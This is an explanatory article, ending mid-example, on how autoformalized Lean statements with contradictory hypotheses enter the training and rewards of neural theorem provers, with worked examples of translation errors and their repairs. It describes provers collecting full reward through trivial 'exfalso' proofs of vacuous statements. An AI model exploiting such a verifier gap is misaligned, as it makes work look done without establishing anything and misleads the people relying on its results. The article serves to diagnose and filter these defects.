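# Vacuous theorem statements with contradictory hypotheses in the training data of neural theorem provers

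## How autoformalized statements become training rewards for provers

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer program can check every step. Many current provers use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Training needs no human grader because Lean accepts or rejects each proof, and the prover is rewarded for those it accepts. Provers need far more theorems to practise on than people have written in Lean, so a second language model usually translates ordinary textbook and competition problems into Lean, a process called autoformalization. This sometimes produces a vacuous theorem, one whose assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem has a correct proof regardless of its conclusion, and the prover is rewarded for a proof that establishes nothing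 of interest.

### A theorem in Lean

Here is a complete theorem with its proof.

```lean
theorem double_pos (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) : 0 < 2 * x := by
  linarith
```

The name `double_pos` is arbitrary. The first pair of parentheses introduces a variable, `x`, of real-number type. The second holds a hypothesis, the assumption that `x` is positive, labeled `h` so that the proof can refer to it. The conclusion, that twice `x` is positive, comes after the colon that follows the parentheses. Everything before `:=` is the statement and everything after it is the proof, here a single tactic, a command that searches for a proof by linear arithmetic. Logicians write Γ for the hypotheses, P for the conclusion, and Γ ⊢ P for the claim that P follows from Γ. The theorem is that, for every real number `x`, if `x` is positive, then so is `2 * x`.

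Tactics can be large and complicated programs, but a bug in one does not threaten the soundness of Lean, according to its manual. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, a fully spelled-out proof in Lean's core logic, and a small program called the kernel does nothing except check these terms.

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in force. It cannot check whether the statement correctly expresses the intended problem. In its section on validating proofs, Lean's official manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The strictest check in that section uses a tool named comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the statement in a trusted file. According to the manual,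 even this check assumes that the trusted statement contains no human error.

Anyone can define a complicated proposition in Lean, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's guidelines for people who claim a formal proof, *Did you prove it?*, therefore require that a Lean expert be able to confirm that the statement matches the claim. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the kernel as a trust boundary and places the translation from informal to formal mathematics outside it.

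A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as its informal source. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records whether Lean confirms a declaration and, separately, whether reviewers (people or AI agents) judge it faithful. The separate records address a practical problem. While a team was using the system to formalize a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a hypothesis that nothing could satisfy entered the project, and people found it only afterward.

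### Why provers practise on translated statements

The largest body of human-written Lean is Mathlib, the community's mathematics library. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that it contains more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. That is a small training set for a language model. Mathlib is also a library of general theory, and *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that its contents differ considerably from the competition-style problems on which researchers usually test provers.

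Adding to it by hand takes years. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, list 11 years for the Kepler conjecture and 6 for the odd order theorem. (These figures cover whole theories with their proofs, so they overstate what it costs to write down one competition problem. But even a single statement needs somebody who knows both the mathematics and Lean.)

Informal mathematics is more plentiful than formal mathematics. When Lin and colleagues began work on Goedel-Prover, the public collection Lean Workbook had 140,000 formal statements, only 15,700 of them with proofs, while Numina had 860,000 informal problems with answers. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses 869,659 problems gathered from the web. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind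 system trained on 80 million autoformalized statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Nobody reads that many statements one by one, and Min and colleagues point out that no sound automatic method exists for checking a translation directly against its informal source.

This form of translation supplies statements without proofs. The prover has to find the proofs itself, which is why it matters so much whether the kernel accepts them.

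### From an informal problem to a verdict

The systems differ in detail, but most of them share a sequence of steps.

1. Researchers collect informal problems. Xin and colleagues concentrated on high-school and undergraduate competition problems, mainly in algebra and number theory, because explicit conditions and a well-defined goal make a problem easier to translate.

2. A language model translates each problem into a Lean statement. For Goedel-Prover, Lin and colleagues trained two translators on different sets of examples so that the same problem would appear in more than one style.

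3. Lean compiles the statement with the word `sorry` where the proof should be. `sorry` is a placeholder that lets a statement through without a proof. Success means that the statement is well formed: its symbols exist and its types fit together. Of 230,000 translations that Lin and colleagues obtained from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 170,000 compiled. The check does not test whether the statement is true, or whether its hypotheses can hold together.

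4. Filters remove some of the statements that compile. Language models grade them for quality or faithfulness, and DeepSeek-Prover's pipeline also has a test for contradictory hypotheses. Xin and colleagues ended up with 712,073 statements. Lin and colleagues ended up with 1.64 million from 928,000 problems, since most problems had two usable translations, and Lean Workbook brought their total to 1.78 million.

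5. The prover searches for proofs. Some provers write a whole proof in one go, while others write one tactic at a time and see from Lean which goals remain. Goedel-Prover's training used 16 attempts per statement in each round. Xin and colleagues searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation in parallel, because they observed that at least 20% of their statements were incorrect even after filtering.

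6. Lean checks every attempt and returns a verdict. One round of checking for Goedel-Prover took 10 hours on 8,000 processors, longer than the 6 hours the prover needed to write the proofs on 64 graphics processors.

7. The verdicts determine how the next version of the prover differs from the last.

The informal problem constrains the formal statement only up to step 4 of this sequence. No later step checks the formal statement against the informal problem, so a mistranslation that passed the filters counts as a theorem like any other.

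### How the verdict trains the prover

Developers turn verdicts into learning by two methods, and *Prover Agent* (2025) treats them as complementary.

The older method is expert iteration. In each round, the prover attempts the statements, and the developers add only the proofs that Lean's kernel accepts to its training data, then retrain it on the enlarged set. Lin and colleagues credit Polu and colleagues with first applying the idea to theorem proving. In the first round, Lin and colleagues used an existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, to write the 16 attempts. When Lean accepted several proofs of a statement, they kept one at random. They then fine-tuned a base model on the collected pairs of statement and proof, used the resulting prover for the next round, and continued for eight rounds. The final collection contained proofs of more than 800,000 statements.

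The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the verdict becomes a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the prover so that high-reward outputs become more likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives the usual definition. For a statement $x$ and a candidate proof $y$,

$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ proves } x\},$$

which is 1 if Lean accepts $y$ as a proof of $x$ and 0 otherwise. Note that $x$ here is the formal statement. The informal problem does not occur in the formula.

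Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used this reward in batches of 256 problems with 32 candidate proofs for each. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the candidates for each statement and makes proofs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, the comparison gives the prover nothing to learn from. Developers therefore look for statements that the current prover solves some of the time. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, kept problems with a pass rate (the share of attempts that Lean accepts) above 0 and at most 0.75, and *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports a window from 1/8 to 1/2. *Goedel-Prover-V2* used expert iteration and reinforcement learning in turn, and calls the combination the standard pipeline.

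Some systems use more than a binary reward of 1 or 0. Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward early in training, which penalized proofs that strayed from the prover's own plan. Kripner and Straka set the reward for a finished proof at $-d$, where $d$ is the depth of the proof tree, so that shorter proofs score higher. Both rewards depend on the form of the proof, not on whether the statement is faithful.

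### Anything follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, every conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. If A and not-A both hold, then "A or P" holds for any claim P, because A holds. But not-A rules out A, so P must hold. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet* ("from falsehood, anything").

Take as hypotheses that `x` is less than 0 and that `x` is greater than 0, and as the conclusion something plainly false.

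```lean
theorem toy (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  exfalso
  linarith
```

The tactic `exfalso` applies the principle by replacing the conclusion with `False`, which can be proved only if the hypotheses contradict each other. Then `linarith` adds the two inequalities, derives 0 < 0, and closes the goal. The proof never uses the equation `2 + 2 = 5`, so the same two tactics would also prove a hard olympiad inequality from the same hypotheses.

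The kernel is right to accept the proof. The theorem is only that 2 + 2 = 5 holds for every real number that is both negative and positive, and no such number exists. Proving 2 + 2 = 5 from the theorem would require such a number, so the proof introduces no inconsistency. A stricter kernel would not help, because the proof contains no error.

In real data, the contradiction is usually harder to spot than in the toy example. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing provers. A mistranslated condition made the problem's hypotheses impossible to satisfy and allowed "a trivial exfalso proof". Xin and colleagues found contradictory hypotheses among the translations for DeepSeek-Prover, so their pipeline tests for them.

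Suppose a translator produces the toy theorem from a garbled exercise and the filters miss it. The statement compiles with `sorry` because it is well formed. A prover can prove it with `exfalso` and `linarith`, and Lean accepts the proof. In expert iteration, the statement and its proof can then enter the training data alongside proofs of real theorems. In reinforcement learning, the proof earns the full reward, $R(x, y) = 1$, the same as a correct proof of a faithfully formalized olympiad problem.

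## What makes a theorem statement vacuous

The toy theorem is vacuous because no real number is both negative and positive. In general, a theorem has the form

$$\forall x,\ \Gamma(x) \rightarrow P(x),$$

where $x$ stands for all the variables at once. The statement is vacuous if no $x$ satisfies Γ. Such a statement is true whatever P is, and the negation of P follows from the same hypotheses. To show that a statement is not vacuous, one needs a witness, a choice of $x$ that satisfies every hypothesis.

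Γ includes variables as well as labelled hypotheses such as `h₁`, and a variable's type restricts the values it can take. According to the Mathlib documentation page *The finite type with n elements*, the elements of `Fin n` are the natural numbers smaller than `n`. `Fin 0` is therefore empty, and a theorem that begins with `(i : Fin 0)` is vacuous even if it has no other hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote one checker for contradictory hypotheses and another for variables that range over empty types. Definitions can also make a theorem vacuous. If nothing meets the requirements that define a new kind of geometric object, every theorem about such objects is vacuous, and a reader who looks only at the theorem will not see why.

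### Unsatisfiable hypotheses and proofs of False

The definition depends on whether any values satisfy Γ. A program cannot try every real number, so the usual evidence for vacuity is a Lean proof of `False` from Γ. If Lean's axioms are sound, such a proof guarantees that Γ has no witness. However, Γ can be unsatisfiable even if no one has such a proof.

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if Lean's logic is consistent, some equations have no solution in the natural numbers but cannot be proved unsolvable in Lean. A theorem that assumes a solution to such an equation is vacuous, but no Lean proof can show that it is. This hardly ever happens with competition problems, but it is easy to write a statement whose vacuity is an open problem.

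```lean
theorem goldbach_exception (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 2 < n) (h₁ : Even n)
    (h₂ : ∀ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q ≠ n) : n % 3 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

Consider a theorem statement whose hypotheses describe an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the statement is vacuous if and only if the conjecture is true.

More often a proof of `False` exists and the search fails to find it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tries two tactics, `omega` for linear arithmetic over the integers and natural numbers, and `simp` for simplification. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool that runs nine automatic provers. In a test on 57 synthetic statements, the tool found three of the four vacuous ones. Ruling out vacuity therefore requires a witness, not just a failed search for a contradiction.

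### Other defects that resemble vacuity

Some statements are easy to prove because the conclusion is trivial.

```lean
theorem trivial_goal (G : Type) [Group G] (h : Nat.card G = 6) :
    ∃ H : Subgroup G, H = H := ⟨⊤, rfl⟩
```

Groups with six elements exist, so the hypotheses can be satisfied and the statement is not vacuous. But the conclusion is trivial because it requires only a subgroup that equals itself, and every subgroup does. The proof would still work without the hypothesis `h`, whereas a vacuous statement can be proved from its hypotheses even if the conclusion is changed.

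Some authors call both defects vacuous. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had language models translate the 1,966 exercises of a graduate algebra textbook and checked the translations for eleven suspicious patterns. The patterns include the conclusion `True`, existential claims such as `∃ x, True` or `∃ x, x = x`, a conclusion of the form `P ∨ ¬P`, and a central concept that the translator defined as `True`. Across the five models, between 0.6% and 4.6% of declarations matched at least one pattern. Of the 76 matches for Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, a model trained specifically for autoformalization, 66 were empty existential claims. None of the patterns tests whether the hypotheses can hold together, so these figures do not measure contradictory hypotheses.

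A false statement differs from a vacuous one and is in one respect its opposite. One exercise in the textbook concerns powers of 1 + p for an odd prime p.

```lean
theorem DF_2_3_21_1 {p n : ℕ} (hp : p.Prime) (hodd : Odd p) (hn : 0 < n) :
    (1 + p) ^ (p ^ (n - 1)) ≡ 1 [ZMOD (p ^ n)] ∧
    ¬ (1 + p) ^ (p ^ (n - 2)) ≡ 1 [ZMOD (p ^ n)] := by
  sorry
```

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found the counterexample p = 3, n = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so `1 - 2` is 0 and the second power is 4, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Lee and colleagues repaired the statement by requiring n to be at least 2. A counterexample satisfies every hypothesis while the conclusion fails, so it is also a witness that the hypotheses are consistent, and a false statement therefore cannot be vacuous. In training, a prover wastes attempts on a false statement and,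 unlike with a vacuous one, earns no reward unless something else in the file is inconsistent.

A translation can also be true and satisfiable but weaker than its source. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312.

```lean
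theorem exercise_4_5_14 {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (hG : card G = 312) : ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal := sorry
```

The translation does not require p to be prime, so a prover can avoid the group theory by choosing p = 1, for which the trivial subgroup satisfies the conclusion. The cyclic group of order 312 satisfies the hypotheses, so no test for contradictions will flag the statement.

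Adding a hypothesis weakens a theorem because the theorem then covers fewer cases. Vacuity is the extreme case, in which contradictory hypotheses leave no cases at all. Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger. In one of the LEAN-GAP patterns, the translator replaces a condition from the exercise with the placeholder `(h : True)`. Lee and colleagues describe this as a weakening, but the theorem must now hold without the condition, so it is stronger than the source and may well be false.

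### Inconsistent axioms and assumed results

The contradiction may also lie outside the theorem, in something that the file takes for granted.

```lean
axiom halve (n : ℕ) : 2 * (n / 2) = n

theorem anything : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  have h := halve 1
  omega
```

Division of natural numbers rounds down, so `halve` is false for odd numbers, and for n = 1 it yields 0 = 1. The theorem `anything` has no hypotheses, so it is not vacuous by the definition. But any statement whose proof can use `halve` is now provable. This is the other way a derivation can disagree with the semantic definition, because Lean can derive `False` from satisfiable hypotheses. A false lemma left with `sorry` causes the same problem if later proofs can cite it.

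An added axiom can be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted 199 findings of unsound axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, but the one axiom they print is a true inequality. A prover can cite this inequality when it should have to prove it, but the axiom doesn't make the rest of the file inconsistent.

Large formalizations often have to assume published theorems that nobody has yet proved in Lean. The formalization in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) has about 240,000 lines of Lean and relies on up to 17 results from the literature. The conjecture is that the only complete positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces, are the known examples, called Wolf spaces. The team made the 17 or fewer assumed results explicit hypotheses of the final theorem instead of declaring them as axioms,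 so the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers can therefore see the assumptions in the theorem statement, and the concern about a bad axiom becomes a concern about whether the hypotheses in Γ contradict each other.

Daura Serrano and colleagues call vacuity the most important failure that can remain even when the code compiles. They see two possible causes: the definitions of the geometric objects might have no instances, or one of the assumed literature results might be false as formalized. Each of these results has no free variables, so it is either true or false, and a single false one makes the final theorem vacuous. Constructing the Wolf spaces in Lean would show that the definitions have instances. The team has not done this, but gives it higher priority than reducing the number of assumed results.

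An earlier version of the project assumed 48 results. The team had an agent running GPT-6-Astra spend several hours trying either to prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15, which they believed was out of reach, or to refute one of the assumptions. The agent did not prove the conjecture in that dimension, but it found that two of the assumptions were wrong. One was an error in the published literature that had been formalized faithfully, and the other did not match its source. Any theorem that assumed either result was therefore vacuous. Yet the team judged that deriving a contradiction from them in Lean would not have been easy, and an automatic search for `False` would probably not have found one.

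The team repaired both assumptions and then proved most of the others in Lean. They also argue that proofs in a vacuous theory would be unlikely to follow the informal argument so closely, or to expose small errors in the manuscript, as theirs did. This is reasonable evidence against a contradiction that the team would have run into while writing the proofs. It is weaker evidence against a false assumption whose consequences have little to do with what the proof uses, and the team accepts that errors may remain.

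### Theorems whose hypotheses should be contradictory

So far a contradiction has been a defect. In a theorem of non-existence it is the content.

```lean
theorem no_rational_sqrt_two (p q : ℕ) (hq : 0 < q)
    (h : p ^ 2 = 2 * q ^ 2) : False := by
  sorry
```

This theorem states that the square root of 2 is irrational by asserting that no natural numbers p and q satisfy the hypotheses. Any statement with the conclusion `False` is true exactly when its hypotheses are unsatisfiable, so every correct theorem of this form counts as vacuous under the definition. The False test, which replaces the conclusion with `False` and looks for a proof, leaves such a statement unchanged. A filter based on the test would discard the theorem if it found a proof.

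One can avoid the problem here by moving the equation to the other side of the colon.

```lean
theorem no_rational_sqrt_two' (p q : ℕ) (hq : 0 < q) :
    p ^ 2 ≠ 2 * q ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

Now p = 0 and q = 1 satisfy the hypotheses. But Lean defines `a ≠ b` as `a = b → False`, so the kernel treats the two theorems as the same proposition. Whether a statement is vacuous therefore depends partly on how its author divides it into hypotheses and conclusion. In classical logic, "Γ implies P" is equivalent to "Γ and not-P imply `False`", so any true theorem can be rewritten in the first form, with contradictory hypotheses.

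Proofs by contradiction routinely use this rewriting. For example, to prove that there is no largest natural number, one assumes that N is the largest and derives a contradiction.

```lean
theorem step (N : ℕ) (h : ∀ n : ℕ, n ≤ N) : N + 1 ≤ N := h (N + 1)
```

The larger proof uses `step` to reach a contradiction, though as a standalone theorem it looks worthless because its hypothesis is impossible and its conclusion is false. A system such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which breaks theorems into subgoals, can produce statements like this whenever the larger proof argues by contradiction.

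Research papers contain much bigger examples. In their informal proof, Daura Serrano and colleagues show that if M is a counterexample to the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture of the smallest possible dimension, then the symmetry group of M has rank at most one. The hypotheses are satisfiable exactly if the conjecture is false. Their main theorem excludes counterexamples up to quaternionic dimension 14, so the lemma's hypotheses are contradictory within that range. Nobody knows whether they are contradictory in higher dimensions. The lemma is legitimate mathematics either way, and their proof depends on it.

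### Hypotheses that hold only in a degenerate case

The definition also misses some statements that a filter should catch. Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate contradictory premises with a problem from FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. The problem is based on an olympiad inequality about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, where aₙ₊₁ = a₁ by convention. They print the Lean version without its conclusion.

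```lean
theorem olymid_ref_base_6282 {n : ℕ} (a : Fin (n + 1) → ℝ)
    (ha : StrictMono a) (han : a n = a 0) : ...
```

In Mathlib, "mono" means increasing, so `ha` is the assumption that `a i < a j` whenever `i < j`. The translator applied it to all n + 1 points, including the last, which is supposed to repeat the first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that `a 0` is both less than `a n` and equal to it, a contradiction.

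That is correct for every n ≥ 1. For n = 0, however, `Fin 1` has only one element. With no two points to compare, any function on it is strictly increasing, and `han` reduces to `a 0 = a 0`. Any real value of `a 0` therefore satisfies the hypotheses as printed, so no correct proof can derive `False` from them.

The full FormalMATH record may contain hypotheses that the paper leaves out. The printed version has no lower bound on n, but it also lacks the source's condition that the numbers are positive. An extra hypothesis `0 < n` would make the statement strictly vacuous. Without it, the statement is nearly vacuous, because a prover has to check the conclusion only for a single number and can prove all other cases by contradiction.

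Zero can also have the opposite effect. Another FormalMATH problem is about a sequence whose terms indexed by the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ for every positive integer n.

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the translation fails to exclude n = 0. Mathlib takes the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies `ha`, and the statement is vacuous. Because `ha` includes the equation for all n, one bad value makes it contradictory, whereas in the olympiad inequality n is a variable of the theorem, so a witness needs only one harmless value.

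People overlook such boundary cases too. Che and colleagues found that a human annotator, labeling 1,321 model-written translations for faithfulness, had marked two versions of a number theory exercise "faithful" although both are false at n = 0.

### Comparing the statement with its source

The missing ingredient in these hard cases is what the source is about. Let $I(x)$ mean that $x$ is one of the cases the source intends. For the olympiad inequality, $I$ requires n to be at least 2, because a chain of inequalities needs two numbers to compare. The condition to look for is then

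$$\neg\exists x,\ I(x) \wedge \Gamma(x),$$

that no intended case satisfies the hypotheses. If $I$ allows every $x$, this is the original definition. With the bound on n, it also covers the strictly increasing example, whatever else the FormalMATH record contains.

The irrationality of the square root of 2 also meets this condition, so a filter must also check whether the source assumes that the objects exist. The contradiction is a defect only when the source does assume this, as in an inequality about n positive numbers. A non-existence theorem states that no such objects exist, and a lemma inside a proof by contradiction assumes something impossible on purpose.

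Sometimes the source problem is itself contradictory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a problem about quadratics f(x) = ax² + bx + c, where a, b and c are positive integers and p < q are primes with f(p) = f(q) = 17 and f(p + q) = 47. Since f(p) = f(q), b must equal −a(p + q), which is negative, so no such quadratics exist. A translator that turned these conditions into hypotheses would produce a statement that is both faithful and vacuous. A filter should still reject that statement, because the problem assumes that solutions exist. The actual translation uses the conditions to define a set and claims that the product of its elements leaves remainder 71 when divided by 100. If that set is empty, its product in Lean is 1, and the statement is false instead of vacuous.

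The Lean statement includes neither $I$ nor the expectation that solutions exist. Che and colleagues ran into the same limit in a different way. Most of the unfaithful statements their tool missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, an error that can be found only by consulting the informal text.

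## How translation produces contradictory hypotheses

In the published examples, the hypotheses look reasonable beside the informal problem, but a detail of their meaning in Lean makes them contradictory. Translators seldom write an obvious contradiction such as `x < 0` next to `x > 0`. The examples below have five different causes, each of which needs a different repair.

### A quantifier with the wrong scope

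Xin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a statement that their own model produced. (`example` introduces a theorem without a name.)

```lean
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) :
    θ = 5 * Real.pi / 3 := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `h₀` is an assumption about every complex number. For z = 1, its first equation becomes the false statement 1 = −1. Xin and colleagues derive `False` in one line, `simpa using h₀ 1`, where `h₀ 1` is the hypothesis at z = 1 and `simpa` does the arithmetic.

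A problem that mentions a complex number z with certain properties rarely assumes that every complex number has them. If Q(z) stands for the properties and P for the conclusion, the problem normally means ∀z (Q(z) → P), but the translator wrote (∀z Q(z)) → P. When P does not mention z, as here, the intended version is equivalent to (∃z Q(z)) → P, so the mistake changes the hypothesis from "some z has these properties" to "every z has these properties".

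In a simpler case, moving the quantifier is the whole repair.

```lean
theorem wrong_scope (z : ℂ) (h : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1) : z ^ 4 = 1 := by
  sorry

theorem right_scope (z : ℂ) (h : z ^ 2 = -1) : z ^ 4 = 1 := by
  linear_combination (z ^ 2 - 1) * h
```

The hypothesis of `wrong_scope` fails at z = 1, while `right_scope` has the witness z = i.

The DeepSeek-Prover statement needs more than that, because its three equations cannot hold even for a single z. If z² = −1, then z⁶ = (z²)³ = −1, but the third equation requires z⁶ = 1. The first two equations also contradict each other, because dividing z³ = −1 by z² = −1 gives z = 1, whose square is 1. The equations z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 are compatible, since z = −1 satisfies both, so z² = −1 must also be removed.

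Deleting `h₀` altogether removes the contradiction but leaves a false statement. The tangent of 5π/3 is −√3, not 2√3, so the conclusion fails for every θ that satisfies `h₁`. The contradiction was the only thing that made the theorem provable. Xin and colleagues do not print the informal problem, so any repair is a guess at what it meant, but this version is at least true and satisfiable:

```lean
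example (θ : ℝ) (h₁ : Real.tan θ = -Real.sqrt 3)
    (h₂ : 3 * Real.pi / 2 < θ ∧ θ < 2 * Real.pi) :
    θ = 5 * Real.pi / 3 := by
  sorry
```

The range in `h₂` is necessary because the tangent repeats every π.

The model that translated this example had 7 billion parameters. Xin and colleagues had fine-tuned it on Mathlib theorems paired with English descriptions written by GPT-4. Their prompt included each problem's answer, which is presumably where 5π/3 comes from. In Mathlib, it is often right for a hypothesis to begin with ∀. For example, in a theorem about additive functions, `∀ x y, f (x + y) = f x + f y` is the correct assumption because the theorem is about f, while x and y range over its inputs. A translator has to work out each letter's role, often from context.

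### A missing lower bound

The second cause is a condition so obvious that mathematicians don't write it down. Problem C6 on the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad is about an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. A finite nonempty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce an early CombiBench translation of this problem, which the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected.

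```lean
def appears (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (U : Σ n, Fin n → Fin 2) : Prop :=
  ∃ k, ∀ i : Fin U.1, U.2 i = W (k + i)

def ubiquitous (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (U : Σ n, Fin n → Fin 2) : Prop :=
  appears W ⟨U.1 + 1, Fin.snoc U.2 0⟩ ∧
  appears W ⟨U.1 + 1, Fin.snoc U.2 1⟩ ∧
  appears W ⟨U.1 + 1, Fin.cons 0 U.2⟩ ∧
  appears W ⟨U.1 + 1, Fin.cons 1 U.2⟩

theorem imosl_2011_c6 (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ)
    (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
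    (hW : Function.Periodic W N)
    (hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N') :
    ∃ (x : Fin n ↪ (Σ k, Fin k → Fin 2)),
      (∀ i, (x i).1 ≠ 0) ∧ (∀ i, ubiquitous W (x i)) := by
  sorry
```

The formal statement represents the letters a and b as the numbers 0 and 1, the infinite word as a function on the integers, and a finite word as a length together with a function on that many positions. `Fin.snoc` adds a letter at the end of a word and `Fin.cons` adds one at the start. These parts are correct, but the hypothesis `hW'`, which is supposed to make N the minimal period, is wrong.

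1. By `hN`, N is greater than a natural number, so N is greater than 0.
2. `hW'` therefore applies to N' = 0, and it follows that 0 is not a period of W.
3. In Mathlib, `Function.Periodic W 0` means that W(z + 0) = W(z) for every z, which is true of any W.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other for every word, so a prover can exploit the contradiction in two lines without using any of the word's letters.

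```lean
  exfalso
  exact hW' 0 (Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN) (by simp [Function.Periodic])
```

On paper, a period is understood to be positive. Mathlib's definition has no such restriction, so the translation has to supply it:

```lean
    (hW' : ∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The word that repeats aab forever satisfies the repaired hypotheses with n = 1 and N = 3, since its minimal period is 3, which exceeds 2¹. The conclusion also holds, because aa, ab and ba all appear, which makes the word U = a ubiquitous.

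The same error can occur in any definition that uses the word "smallest", because the definition rules out every smaller number and 0 tends to have the property in question trivially. To write that m is the smallest exponent with gᵐ = 1, a translator may assume that gᵏ ≠ 1 for all k < m, which fails at k = 0 because g⁰ = 1. If L is the least common multiple of two numbers, the assumption that no smaller number is a common multiple fails at 0, which is a multiple of every number.

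Prompts now include reminders about this. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) reproduces prompts stating that `n : ℕ` includes 0 and that "positive integer" requires the extra hypothesis `0 < n`. That reminder would have prevented the FormalMATH error over the divisors of n, where the source specified positive integers. It is less clear that it would have helped with C6, where "positive integer" describes only n and the missing bound is on N'.

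### Natural-number arithmetic and default values

A formula copied exactly from the source can change meaning depending on the type of its variables. Suppose the exercise is "half of n is 3; find n".

```lean
theorem half_of_n (n : ℕ) (h : 1 / 2 * n = 3) : n = 6 := by
  norm_num at h
```

Since n is a natural number, Lean also treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers, and `/` rounds down. So `1 / 2` is 0, `0 * n` is 0, and the hypothesis reduces to 0 = 3. The tactic `norm_num` carries out this calculation and closes the goal without checking whether n is 6. Giving the fraction a type is enough to repair the statement.

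```lean
theorem half_of_n' (n : ℕ) (h : (1 / 2 : ℚ) * n = 3) : n = 6 := by
  sorry
```

Lean now converts n to a rational number before multiplying, and n = 6 is a witness.

A small change to the formula would make the theorem false instead of vacuous. If the translator had written `n / 2 = 3`, still in the natural numbers, both 6 and 7 would satisfy the hypothesis, and 7 would be a counterexample.

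It also matters which side of the colon the formula is on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote a translation of the problem of finding the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9, which is 5.

```lean
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5 := by sorry
```

With rounding, the condition becomes 0 < n/9, which first holds at n = 9, so the theorem is false. In `half_of_n`, the same rounding occurred in a hypothesis and made the theorem vacuous.

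Natural-number subtraction creates a similar hazard because it stops at zero. Another of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for t between 1 and 6 and asks when P = 160. The Lean version states the equation in the conclusion, which makes the theorem false. A translator could just as easily have made the equation a hypothesis, which would have been contradictory.

```lean
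theorem day (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6)
    (hP : t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160) : t = 2 := by
  sorry
```

For t = 2, the correct calculation is 4 − 24 + 180 = 160, but in the natural numbers 4 − 24 is 0, so the total is 180. The difference is never below 0 for any t, so the left side is always at least 180. `hP` is therefore impossible and the theorem is vacuous. Declaring `(t : ℤ)` fixes this, because the equation then factors as (t − 2)(t − 10) = 0 and the bounds leave only t = 2.

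Functions with default values cause the last kind of this error. In informal mathematics, division by zero is undefined, and a reader leaves out the points where it would occur. In Lean, division is defined everywhere and `x / 0` is 0, so a hypothesis about all x includes those points.

```lean
theorem quotient (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ∀ x : ℝ, f x / x = x ^ 2 + 1) :
    f 2 = 10 := by
  sorry
```

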